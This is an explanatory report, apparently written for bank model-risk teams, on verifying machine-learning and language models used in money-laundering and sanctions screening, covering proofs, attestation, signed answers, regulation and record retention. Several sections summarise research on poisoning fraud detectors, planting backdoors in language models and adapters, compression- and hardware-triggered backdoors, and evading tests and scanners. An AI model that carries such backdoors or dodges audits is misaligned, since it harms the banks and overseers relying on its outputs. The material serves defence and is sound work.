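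One row contained an absurd ratio of loan to property value, probably a placeholder for missing data, which kept the proof for its group from finishing. The researchers then limited extreme values in every row by a fixed rule, which solved the problem but also changed the true difference in approval rates from 9.1 to 6.5 percentage points. A bank that could choose its cleaning rules after seeing the data might therefore choose its result, so it should have to publish the rules first.

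A dishonest bank could cheat in other ways. The design uses a random number from the examiner to select the rows, but the experiment used a fixed piece of text. The bank also did not have to commit to the full set of records before the selection, so it could have removed inconvenient ones. Uddin and colleagues proposed fixes for both problems but did not test them.

They tested what happens when the bank changes the model. A proof from one version failed, as it should, when they checked it with the key for a retrained version. However, their software does not produce a separate commitment to the weights, so the examiner would still need evidence that the checking key belonged to the release that the validation team had signed.

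The paper maps nine requirements to statements that a bank could prove. The researchers implemented two of them, fair lending and calibration. They also applied the ninth, the rule for cleaning data, but describe it as a precondition rather than a supervisory control. The others, such as stress testing and independent validation, remain proposals. The mapping follows SR 11-7, US guidance on model risk that regulators had already replaced in April 2026, so a bank would need to update the mapping.

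The bank could not use this software for its own scoring model. When Uddin and colleagues tried to load a gradient-boosted model with just ten trees, the program rejected it. To support such models, somebody would have to rebuild every decision in the trees from simpler operations.

If that became practical, the method would suit the share of known mules who score 8 or more, a useful monitoring statistic, because the bank could prove the counts in groups and add them up. The proof would not reduce sampling error, so with 200 known mules, a detection rate of 82 percent would still have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

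### Testing a vendor's service from outside

When the bank sends names to the vendor's servers, it may have no hardware reports or proofs to check. It can still test whether the answers look like those of the model it paid for.

Audits of language-model services suggest that checking which model ran is worthwhile. One such audit, *Real Money, Fake Models*, summarised by Guan (2026) in *AEX*, examined unofficial services that claim to offer well-known companies' models. It found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. Nearly 46 percent of the endpoints tested failed a check of the model's identity, and a measure of their usefulness differed from the official service's by up to 47 percent. An established vendor with a contract has more to lose than an anonymous reseller, so these rates probably overstate the risk to a bank.

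The identity check was a form of fingerprinting, which uses questions that models tend to answer differently. Another approach, Model Equality Testing, compares a service's answers with those of a trusted copy. According to Guan, its developers found that many endpoints gave a different range of answers from the model they were supposed to offer.

Suppose the bank rented a hosted version of its open-weight language model. It could send 100 prompts to both the service and its own copy, collect ten answers to each prompt from both, and measure how different the two sets of answers were. A language model's answers vary by chance, so some difference is normal. To see how much, software can mix the answers to each prompt, divide them at random into two sets, and measure the difference again, repeating this 1,000 times. If the real difference is larger than 990 of the random ones, chance is unlikely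 to explain it.

A large difference does not show whether the vendor substituted a cheaper model, compressed the right one or added hidden instructions. The audit also found services that passed identity checks but still behaved differently. A dishonest vendor that recognised the test prompts could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The bank should therefore change its tests regularly and mix them with ordinary requests.

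The name-matching model is easier to test because it should always give the same percentage for the same pair of names. The bank can keep the vendor's old container image, which contains version 4.2, and compare its output with the hosted service's. Any difference would mean something had changed.

### Signing the request and the answer

A vendor could also sign each answer. Guan proposes AEX, an extension for services that exchange data in JSON, a common text format. When the bank sends a name, its software includes a random number. The service puts the request into a standard form, so that spacing and field order do not matter, and computes a digest of the request and the random number. It does the same with its answer, then signs the two digests together.

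The bank can later prove that the vendor gave a 91 percent match for that name. The check fails if anyone alters the answer on the way or attaches the signature to a different request. When an answer arrives in pieces, as a language model's often does, AEX links the pieces' digests in a chain, so the bank can also tell if one is missing.

A gateway such as LiteLLM may add default settings to a request or remove private details from it, which would change the request's digest. AEX lets a trusted gateway sign a record linking the digests from before and after the change. The bank can then distinguish an approved change from tampering.

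In Guan's prototype, checking an answer typically took between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds. These tests ran on one computer with a simulated model, so they show that the software works but not how it would perform with a real vendor.

AEX does not prove which weights produced an answer, so a vendor could run a cheap model and sign its output. But if the answer includes a field such as "model version: 4.2", the signature covers that too. If the bank later runs version 4.2 on the same names and gets 74 percent instead of the original 91, it has evidence, signed by the vendor, that something was wrong.

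### Silent updates and what to ask for by contract

A vendor may change a model without meaning any harm. Suppose it improves how its name-matching model handles Arabic spellings, but the new version scores some Russian names slightly lower. The bank's minimum match is still 85 percent, so a few sanctioned people who used to score 87 now score 83 and raise no alert. The bank has changed nothing, and the service appears to work normally.

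The bank can check for such changes by running the same 3,000 pairs of names every day. If an update changes one result in a thousand, the test has about a 95 percent chance of catching it. Each pair should contain a customer's name and a fixed watchlist entry, so that ordinary updates to the sanctions list do not affect the results. The bank should include many pairs that score close to 85, because a small change matters most there.

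Daily tests detect an update only after the vendor has made it. A contract can require notice beforehand and give the bank evidence that it cannot produce itself. The bank could ask the vendor to:

- include the exact model version in every answer, and sign the answers;
- give 30 days' notice of a new version, and let the bank run both versions during that time;
- report urgent fixes within a day if there was no time for notice;
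- supply test results, known weaknesses and a list of components for each version;
- keep every old version for as long as the bank must keep its records, or deposit copies with an independent company;
- let the bank's auditor and supervisor rerun past decisions;
- provide attestation reports if the service runs on confidential hardware.

Old versions are especially valuable. If the vendor deletes version 4.2, nobody can rerun a decision it made last March, even if the bank saved the request and the signed answer. The deleted model's digest would only be useful for identifying a copy, if somebody found one.

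A vendor may refuse some of these terms, especially if the bank is a small customer. The version number and advance notice take little effort to provide, so they are probably the best terms to ask for first. The bank should still run its own tests, since a dishonest or careless vendor could break the contract without the bank noticing.

### Comparing the methods

The table compares the main options. The costs come from different tests on different hardware, so they are only a rough guide.

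| Method | What an outsider must trust | Cost | Models | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the model | That the logged inputs are genuine | Very low for decision trees | Any model that gives repeatable results | Nothing, from the person checking |
| Remote attestation | The chip makers, the server's physical security and the reviewed program | Often a few percent for long jobs; about a millisecond per score with the program's own key | Almost any; tested on neural networks and language models | Model and data |
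| Proof of one score | The mathematics, the circuit and, in some systems, the way their starting values were generated | About 0.7 seconds for a small neural network | Mostly simple models and neural networks | Model, and the input if necessary |
| Proof of a statistic | The same, plus the choice of rows | 4 to 15 seconds per 1,024 rows | Tested on logistic regression | Model and individual rows, but not the counts |
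| Statistical tests | That the vendor does not recognise the tests | The price of the requests | Any, if the bank has a trusted copy or earlier answers | The vendor's model |
| AEX | The vendor | About a millisecond per answer | Any behind a JSON service | Everything except the request and answer |
| Contract terms | The vendor's records and honesty | Negotiation and staff time | Any | Whatever the two sides agree |

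Another option is secure multi-party computation, in which several organizations run a model together without any of them seeing all the data. It needs no special hardware, but the organizations must not collude. It is also slow. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite a system that took 30 seconds to classify one image and exchanged gigabytes of data.

Uddin and colleagues consider attestation faster and simpler to use today, and zero-knowledge proofs better for a supervisor who does not want to depend on a hardware company. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested zero-knowledge proofs that would be vulnerable to a large quantum computer. They accept this for a one-off audit, but a bank that needs evidence to last for decades should use a different kind of proof or keep the model and data so that it can generate a new proof.

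Rerunning a random sample of scores is probably the best method at present for the example bank's supervisor. It works with gradient-boosted trees, needs no new technology, and uses records the bank should keep anyway. Attestation would be more useful for the vendor's service, particularly if the vendor rents its servers from a cloud provider. Until the vendor offers it, the bank can compare the service each day with its saved copy of version 4.2.

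## Which attacks leave every signature valid?

If somebody corrupts a model before the validation team signs it, the digests, signatures and lineage records can all be accurate. The example bank's supervisor could rerun a sample of scores and find that they all match even if the model misses launderers, because a match shows only that the bank ran the release it signed.

In finance, an attacker may not need to break into anything to do this. The scoring model learns from past transactions made by the bank's customers, so a launderer with an account also supplies training data.

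### Poisoning a detector with payments

Data poisoning is the corruption of a model through the data it learns from. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, distinguishes between poisoning labels and features. Changing a label directly usually takes an insider, such as an analyst who closes a friend's alerts as innocent. But a customer can influence the features by choosing how to move money. The customer may also get the label "innocent" without an insider's help, because banks often treat payments that nobody questioned as normal.

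In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) simulated an attack of this kind on payment-fraud detectors. The criminals have already infected some customers' devices, so they can watch those customers' payments and send money in their names. They train their own imitation of the bank's detector and use it to discard planned frauds that look suspicious. If the bank misses one of the remaining frauds, it records the payment as legitimate and later trains its detector on it. The criminals then try larger amounts.

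The researchers tested six detectors on real transfers from an Italian bank, with artificial frauds added. Each attack had 30 victims and lasted eight weeks, and the bank retrained its detector every week or two. The table shows four of the detectors against the greediest criminals, with retraining every two weeks. A random forest combines many decision trees, as gradient boosting does, but trains them separately.

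| Detector | Stolen by criminals who knew nothing about the detector | Frauds that got through | Victims the bank eventually protected | Stolen by criminals who knew everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €65,107 | 49% | 91% | €347,093 |
| Gradient boosting (XGBoost) | €264,530 | 70% | 71% | €468,046 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | 73% | 70% | €871,092 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | 78% | 60% | €488,120 |

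In these four tests, the criminals' poisoned payments made up only about one to two in every 10,000 transactions when they knew nothing about the detector. Criminals who knew everything about it were never caught, so a bank has good reason to keep its model confidential.

The amounts stolen include frauds that would have got through without any retraining, so they do not measure how much the poisoning helped. The criminals also needed a set of real bank transfers to train their imitation. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that these transfers would be difficult to get, and in the experiment they came from the same bank's earlier records.

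Unlike these fraudsters, launderers can use their own accounts, so they don't need to infect anyone's device. But a launderer may never learn whether a transfer raised an alert, while a fraudster finds out quickly whether a payment went through. The experiment does not show which of these differences matters more.

*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) argues, by contrast, that fraudsters would find it very hard to poison a model in production by injecting enough transactions to shift it. This seems right for an attacker who wants to change how the model treats every customer, but Paladini's criminals only needed it to misjudge 30 of them.

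Confirmed crimes are also rare in training data, so a small amount of poisoned data may have more effect than its share of the total suggests. *TRACK* (Lim, Tae and colleagues, 2027) used five datasets for detecting money laundering, in which between 0.03 and 0.95 percent of transactions were flagged. At the low end, that is three in 10,000, so poisoned examples at a rate of two in 10,000 would be two-thirds as common as flagged ones.

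Cruder poisoning can do more damage but is easier to notice. In an experiment on insurance claims in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), poisoning cut the share of frauds detected from 88 to 47 percent and overall accuracy from 97 to 75 percent. Any competent validation team would reject a model whose accuracy had fallen that far.

Launderers can also evade a model without changing it. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) considers a launderer who reroutes illicit transfers through other criminal accounts to fool a trained model. The paper assumes, as a worst case, that the launderer knows all the model's parameters. Signatures can't detect this attack because every file is genuine. If the bank later trains on the rerouted payments as examples of innocent behaviour, the attack also poisons the training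 data.

### Defending the training data

Paladini's criminals imitated their victims' habits, so a bank that looked for unusual records before training would probably miss their payments. A random audit is also unlikely to find them. If two in 10,000 transactions are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has only about an 18 percent chance of containing one, and an analyst would still have to recognise it.

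Paladini and colleagues had more success with artificial examples. They altered legitimate payments to resemble what a careful criminal might do, labelled them as fraud, and added the ones the detector had missed to the training data. With XGBoost, this almost completely stopped criminals who had limited knowledge of the detector. But false positives rose by 13 to 83 percent, depending on the type of detector. The example bank would have to decide whether its analysts could handle the extra alerts.

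The defence also requires a trusted dataset from before the attack. Paladini's team had one because experts had inspected the bank's transfers by hand. The example bank could build a smaller one from thoroughly investigated cases, including some that never raised an alert. It could then test every new release on those cases as well as on recent data.

### How many documents does it take to backdoor a language model?

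A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The example bank's language model learned from a huge collection of text, much of it probably from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker might therefore be able to plant a backdoor without access to the model's developer.

In 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stayed nearly constant across the model sizes they tested (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had assumed that the attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250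 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish, then checked whether each model produced gibberish after the phrase.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and for them the 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of their training text. In fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than the number of clean ones, even when the researchers increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

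Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and an analyst would notice it immediately. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour and included the later training. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch, then trained them further on clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program.

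When 0.1 percent of the original text was poisoned, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily occur in ordinary work. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the figure was 10.5 percent. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked much better than sample conversations that demonstrated it, and they would be harder for a developer to filter out.

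The 0.1 percent came to roughly 500,000 documents, far more than 250. In a single training run, the researchers also tried 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, and the command appeared on only 1.4 percent of prompts. The number needed probably depends heavily on the behaviour and the trigger, so the 250 figure should not be applied to every backdoor. However, the attack became more effective as the models grew, and many models in use are far larger than 4 billion parameters.

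None of these experiments involved summaries of financial alerts. A comparable backdoor might make the example bank's model leave out certain transfers when a particular phrase appeared. Customers write the references on their own payments, so a launderer might be able to supply the phrase. The bank can reduce the risk by checking with an ordinary program that each summary mentions every important feature and amount the model was given. It should also run the model without permission to execute commands or open network connections, since the model only needs to write text.

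If the bank later fine-tunes the model on its analysts' past summaries, it should look closely at who wrote them, because a few dozen bad examples could be enough to poison the model. Searching for harmful text may not find these examples. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the poisoned examples contained only a word of agreement, such as "Sure", and no harmful content.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

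Passing every test would not prove that a model has no backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proved this for the case where a dishonest company trains a customer's model. The paper gives two main ways to build such a backdoor, which rely on different assumptions.

The first works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, the same tool that protects the bank's model files. The dishonest company builds a public key into the model. The altered model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it gives the unaltered model's answer.

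A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ, so if the signature scheme is secure, no practical amount of testing will find such an input. The proof covers testers who can only submit inputs and see the results. Someone who could inspect the weights might find the part that checks signatures.

The second construction stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler kind of model, based on random Fourier features, in which the trainer draws many random numbers and then fits a simple formula on top of them. The dishonest company follows the normal training procedure on the real data but draws its random numbers from a secretly chosen pattern. Distinguishing these numbers from ordinary random ones would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.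 The researchers also gave a version for a simple type of neural network, under a different assumption.

The lineage record for such a model could list the right data, code and settings, and only the random numbers would have been chosen dishonestly. To check such a model, the bank could choose the random starting value itself, require the company to use it, and then repeat the training.

These theorems do not show that every backdoor is undetectable. The second one does not cover gradient-boosted trees or modern language models. The backdoor in the first would be awkward to use against the bank's scoring model, because the launderer would need precise control over many inputs, and most of the 280 features are summaries that the bank computes. The result matters more for the vendor's name-matching model, which the bank can test but not inspect. Good test results are evidence that the model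 usually works, but they cannot rule out a backdoor.

### Backdoored models and adapters

In practice, it is much simpler for an attacker to download an open-weight model, add a backdoor and publish the result than to poison a developer's training data. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes backdoored coding models that one person made, each in between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor. When asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, the models included malicious code every time. These results come from a security vendor.

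Even that much training may be unnecessary. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft researchers developed a technique called Lazarus, which plants a backdoor by making small changes to a model's weights without retraining. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), another Microsoft team, warn in *Trained to betray* that both poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

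Many people share adapters instead of whole models. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves, and the most common type is LoRA. Suppose the example bank found an adapter that improved its summaries of trade-finance cases. The language model would still match its publisher's signature, and the adapter could carry a valid signature from its author, but the combination might contain a backdoor. According to *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, an attacker can add a backdoor to somebody else's adapter without access to its training data.

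A talk at an OWASP conference (2026) described a backdoor for a language model that Cisco makes for security analysts. The speakers inserted 136 kilobytes of new weights between two of the model's layers. A strict check of the whole folder should catch such weights if somebody added them after signing, but it would pass if an insider at the publisher added them before signing.

*Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) presents a way to plant backdoors outside language models, in neural networks that read sequences of financial transactions. The poisoned model is meant to make the same predictions as a clean one on genuine data. The example bank's decision trees are a different type of model, but a vendor's transaction-monitoring product might use such a network.

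### Behaviour that appears only after compression or on certain hardware

A malicious publisher can prepare a model's weights so that they behave well until somebody compresses them. The bank could download a signed model such as IBM's Granite, test it thoroughly and then compress it on its own build server. This would prevent a stranger from tampering with the compressed file, but it would not prevent an attack by the publisher.

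The attack exploits rounding. If compression rounds each weight to the nearest tenth, any original weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3, so the publisher can choose any value in that range without changing the compressed model. With billions of weights, this may give the publisher enough freedom to make the original model behave normally while its compressed version is harmful. Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 for the GGUF format, with attacks that included making a model write insecure code.

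Liu and Tsai point out that recreating the compressed file would not reveal this attack, because it would produce the same harmful file. A publisher could also choose a calibration file that steers the compression, and a record of that file's digest would show only which file the publisher used.

Hardware can also trigger a backdoor. In a demonstration by the security company CertiK, a backdoor stayed inactive on an NVIDIA graphics processor, but the same weights ran a command on an Apple computer. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) attributes this to tiny differences in how the two chips round numbers. CertiK prepared the models itself, and the demonstration does not show that anyone has used the method in a real attack.

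The example bank should therefore run its final tests on the compressed model, using the same type of hardware and the same software as in production. The validation team's signed statement should name the model, hardware type and software tested. If the bank later moves to a different graphics processor, it should repeat the tests even though no file has changed. A model containing a backdoor with an ordinary trigger could still pass these tests.

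### How well do scanners find backdoors?

Some scanners check the weights for signs of a backdoor without running the model, so they can be used without knowing the trigger. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* describes one that measures how strongly an adapter's changes are concentrated in a few directions, which tends to differ between backdoored and clean adapters. It was 97 percent accurate on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for one language model, with fewer than 2 percent false positives.

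Those figures suggest that the scanner missed a larger share of the backdoors than "97 percent" might imply. If they apply to all 500 adapters, it made about 15 mistakes, of which at most eight were false positives, so it missed at least about seven of the 100 backdoors. Another version of the paper (2026) reports that the scanner cleanly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones for all three language models it covers.

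At a false-positive rate of 2 percent, a bank that checks 20 adapters a year could expect a false alarm about once every two and a half years, which would be only a minor problem. A site that scanned 100,000 adapters could have up to 2,000 false alarms, and if backdoors were rare, most of the adapters it flagged would be harmless.

Security vendors have also announced scanners:

- **Microsoft.** Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signs of a backdoor in a language model's behaviour and a method for recovering the trigger. Microsoft told The Hacker News (2026) that its scanner has a low false-positive rate.
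- **CrowdStrike.** CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), from November, presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before a company deploys them.

Before relying on either, the example bank should ask how many backdoors the scanner misses and how often it flags clean models, preferably in tests that someone else ran. It should also ask whether those tests included attackers who knew how the scanner worked. Researchers usually make the backdoored models themselves, using known methods, but a real attacker could keep changing a model until the scanner no longer flagged it.

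Removing a backdoor is difficult without finding the trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors in 16 language models by adding a fixed adjustment to the numbers inside each model as it ran. An adjustment based on general questions about deception worked no better than a random one. One based on the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger. If the example bank strongly suspects a backdoor, replacing the language model is probably safer than repairing it.

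These scanners are designed for language models or their adapters. A bank cannot assume they would work on its decision trees.

### Compromised signers and build systems

An attacker who controls a trusted build system can get a genuine signature on malicious software. This happened to SolarWinds, whose network management software many organizations use. Attackers put malware on the company's build server, where it replaced one source file while the server was compiling the program. In 2020, SolarWinds distributed the resulting updates with its own valid signature. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version.

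LiteLLM's malicious October release is a more recent example from AI software. Neither attack altered a model's weights, but a similar attack could work on a training server. For instance, malware could change the investigator labels in memory after the server had computed their digest. The server would then sign a record that lists the approved labels as the training data.

An insider may be able to get a bad release signed without malware. A validator who is allowed to sign releases can sign it deliberately, or approve it without reading the test report. A senior employee could also pressure the validator into signing. In all these cases, the deployment software would find an authorized signature that matches the file.

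### Requiring more than one signature

A bank can make such attacks harder through separation of duties, meaning no one person can complete a sensitive task alone. At the example bank, the people who develop the scoring model should not approve it, and neither developers nor approvers should be able to change the deployment rules. The bank could also require signatures from any two of three senior validators.

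If each validator's key has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are unrelated, the chance that a thief gets at least two of the three keys is about 0.03 percent, compared with 1 percent if the bank relied on one validator. Requiring only two of the three validators also lets the bank release a model when one is away.

In reality, the thefts may well be related. If all three validators log in through the same service, an attacker who takes over that service might be able to sign as any of them. The bank would get more protection if the signers used separate devices and if different administrators managed their accounts.

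Several honest signers can also be deceived at once. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, even though several people had to approve the transfer. The hackers had altered the web page the signers used so that it showed a routine transfer while the signers were approving something else. The example bank's validators could make a similar mistake if they all relied on one dashboard to identify the release they were signing. At least one validator should compute the digest on a separate computer.

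Two build servers under different administrators can provide a stronger check. If both train the gradient-boosted model and get the same digest, malware on only one of them cannot have changed the result. The bank could require a signature from each server.

More signatures do not help if every signer relies on the same bad evidence. Both servers would train on the same poisoned payments and produce the same faulty model. Three validators who read the same test report would all miss a backdoor that the test did not trigger. It would be more useful for one of them to design different tests or investigate customers the model rates as safe.

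Extra approvals also take time. If the bank requires three signatures for every small change, staff may start signing without looking. The bank could keep the strictest rule for new models, thresholds and changes to the deployment rules, and use a lighter one for routine updates.

### How signed records help after an attack

A valid signature on a harmful model identifies the key used to approve it, so investigators can start by asking whether the key's owner was dishonest, careless or the victim of a theft. This may also discourage insiders, who know that a false approval can be traced to them. Signatures are less useful for identifying a customer who poisoned the training data, because the customer signed nothing. Investigators would have to use the payment records, which at least identify the accounts involved.

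Once investigators know which data or model was bad, the bank can use its lineage graph to find the affected releases. It can then return to an earlier release or retrain without the suspect data. Choosing a safe starting point may be hard after a slow attack. The criminals in Paladini's paper began with amounts that looked normal for each victim, so the first poisoned payments might be months older than the first one noticed. A trusted dataset with a signed digest helps because the bank can confirm that nobody has changed it since the experts checked it.

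If researchers later announce that a certain phrase triggers a backdoor in the bank's language model, the bank can also search the saved inputs from old alerts for that phrase. If nobody knows the trigger, it can have a different model summarise the same inputs and compare the results with the saved summaries, starting with alerts that analysts dismissed after reading the original summary.

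## What do financial regulators require, and does any rule demand signatures or bills of materials?

A search through old alerts works only if the bank kept the right records, and the law rarely specifies technical records. None of the main rules on financial monitoring in the United States, the European Union, Britain or Singapore requires a bank to sign its models cryptographically. From December 2027, one binding law, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, will require companies that sell software to produce software bills of materials. At the example bank, this would apply only to the vendor of the name-matching model.

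Several rules require a bank to document its alert thresholds, test changes or track the libraries it uses, and technical records can help with all three.

Statutes and regulations are binding, and a supervisor can fine a bank for breaking them. Supervisory guidance describes what an agency considers good practice, but a bank may choose another method. Voluntary standards, such as the CISA and G7 minimum elements for bills of materials, have no legal force unless a law or contract refers to them.

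Card companies wrote PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, and businesses that handle card data generally have to accept it by contract. Since March 2025, it has required an inventory of the third-party components in custom-built software. The example bank's trial fraud model would probably need such an inventory if it processed card numbers.

### American law on monitoring

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, requires a bank to have internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. FinCEN's programme rule for banks adds ongoing monitoring of customers. FinCEN proposed rewriting its programme rules in July 2024, so the wording may have changed, but the four basic duties come from the statute. These duties leave the choice of technology to the bank. A signed validation report could be evidence of independent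 testing if the people who signed it were independent.

Congress came closer to asking for technical records in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which told the Treasury to set standards for how firms test their monitoring technology. Under the Act, these standards could require firms to show regulators a system's configuration, algorithms and validation results on request. The Treasury had still not issued the standards five years later.

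New York's Part 504, in force since 2017, is much more specific. It applies to banks that the state charters or licenses, including branches of foreign banks, and to money transmitters and check cashers. They must:

- document their detection scenarios, with the assumptions, parameters and thresholds behind them;
- test the system from end to end, before and after putting it into use;
- identify every source of data and check that the data arrive complete and accurate;
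- control, report and audit changes to the system.

Each April, the board or a senior officer must certify to the state that the firm complies, and the firm must keep the supporting records for five years.

If Part 504 applied to the example bank, the bank's lineage graph could supply much of this evidence. The threshold's node would show which release the threshold of 8 belonged to, and the signed approval would show who tested it. But the bank could also comply with ordinary documents and a well-kept change log. Metro Bank's case suggests that, for the data feeds, a daily count of transactions would be more useful than a signature.

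### How long must a bank keep the records?

An American bank must keep each suspicious activity report and its supporting documents for five years after filing. At the example bank, those documents would probably include the alert and the language model's summary, if the investigator relied on them.

Banks must keep many payment records for five years, but if a payment raised no alert, the Bank Secrecy Act rules do not require the bank to keep the score, threshold or model that led it to ignore the payment. The government can seek civil penalties for up to six years after a transaction, so a bank that deleted all its records after five years might have no evidence to defend itself.

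In March 2025, the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers most American sanctions, extended its retention period for sanctions records from five years to ten, matching a new, longer time limit for bringing cases. The rule covers records of transactions subject to sanctions and does not mention screening software. But if an official asks in 2035 why a payment went through in 2026, the bank will want the watchlist and software version it used at the time, as well as the payment details.

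Storage cost is a poor reason to delete the version records. The 32-byte digests for ten million scores a day would take about 1.2 terabytes over ten years, which fits on one ordinary disk. The feature values would take much more space, so the bank might reasonably delete them sooner, once the legal retention periods have passed.

Under an SEC rule, American brokers such as Merrill must also store required electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite, or keep a time-stamped audit trail from which they can recreate the originals. A broker could use a hash-linked log for this, but the rule does not require one.

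In the EU and Britain, banks generally have to keep customer records for five years after the relationship ends. Under EU market abuse rules, a firm that examines a suspicious trade and decides not to report it must also keep a record of its reasons for five years. This requirement doesn't cover trades that the surveillance system never flagged.

### The new American guidance on models

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7, which had been the main American guidance on model risk since 2011. The new guidance is called SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a 2021 statement about models used for anti-money-laundering compliance, and those models now come under the general guidance.

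The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The definition excludes fixed rules that don't use such theories. A footnote also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies describe as new and rapidly changing.

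The guidance covers the example bank's scoring model and the vendor's learned name-matching model, but not the language model or the fixed rules that the bank would use if the scoring model failed. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can matter to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models.

The agencies consider models that help meet regulatory requirements to be generally riskier than other models, so the two in-scope models would probably deserve close attention. However, the guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism".

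Its treatment of records is brief:

- **Inventories.** The agencies call a comprehensive model inventory "common industry practice" and write that an effective one has enough information to understand the risks.
- **Documentation.** Adequate documentation helps a bank keep operating, track exceptions and fix problems. The guidance has no list of documents.
- **Vendors.** A bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but the same principles apply. It should try to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and should monitor the results.

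The guidance does not mention digests, signatures or bills of materials. An inventory entry such as "alert-scoring model, version 12" might be enough to follow it. That entry would stay the same if somebody swapped the model file, so adding the file's digest would make the inventory much more useful for very little work.

In the guidance, the agencies also recommend looking at the combined risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods. The example bank could use its lineage graph to find every model trained on the contractor's 3,000 worthless labels, which it couldn't do with a list that didn't record each model's training data.

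### Can a bank ignore the guidance?

The agencies can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. A bank that failed to report suspicious transactions because it ran the wrong model could therefore face action, even though departing from SR 26-2 is not in itself grounds for criticism. On 27 August, the OCC and FDIC issued a final rule that makes it harder for them to call a practice unsafe or unsound, according to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026).

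An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, welcomes the end of a framework that fitted language models badly but warns about leaving nothing in its place. It predicts that examiners will keep asking questions anyway. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which advises Congress, had found that SR 11-7 was legally a "rule" despite being labelled guidance. That finding concerned a law requiring agencies to send new rules to Congress, and it did not make every recommendation in SR 11-7 binding on banks.

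In April, the OCC said the agencies would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative models. Under SR 26-2, each bank decides how to control generative models until the agencies adopt guidance on them.

### What examiners may ask about the language model

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The US government recently adopted the term "super intelligence" for technologies it used to call artificial intelligence, and it does not mean that a system is more intelligent than people. The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative models and agents, because the principles in SR 26-2 already cover other models.

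The OCC's framework has 16 components. Several of those described in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, overlap with the records discussed here. A bank's inventory may record where a system came from, who owns it and what it is allowed to do. Data governance may cover lineage and retention, including prompts, outputs and logs. Cybersecurity controls may cover the integrity of data and models.

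For the language model, the example bank could give an examiner the publisher's signature, the digest of the prompt and the summaries it saved with old alerts. A signature check when the server loads the model would be direct evidence of a control on the model's integrity. Vendor risk and documentation come under what the OCC calls assurance, meaning evidence that controls continue to work. A signed file list from last year would be weak evidence of that on its own. A log of daily signature checks and regular tests confirming that a bad file fails would be better evidence.

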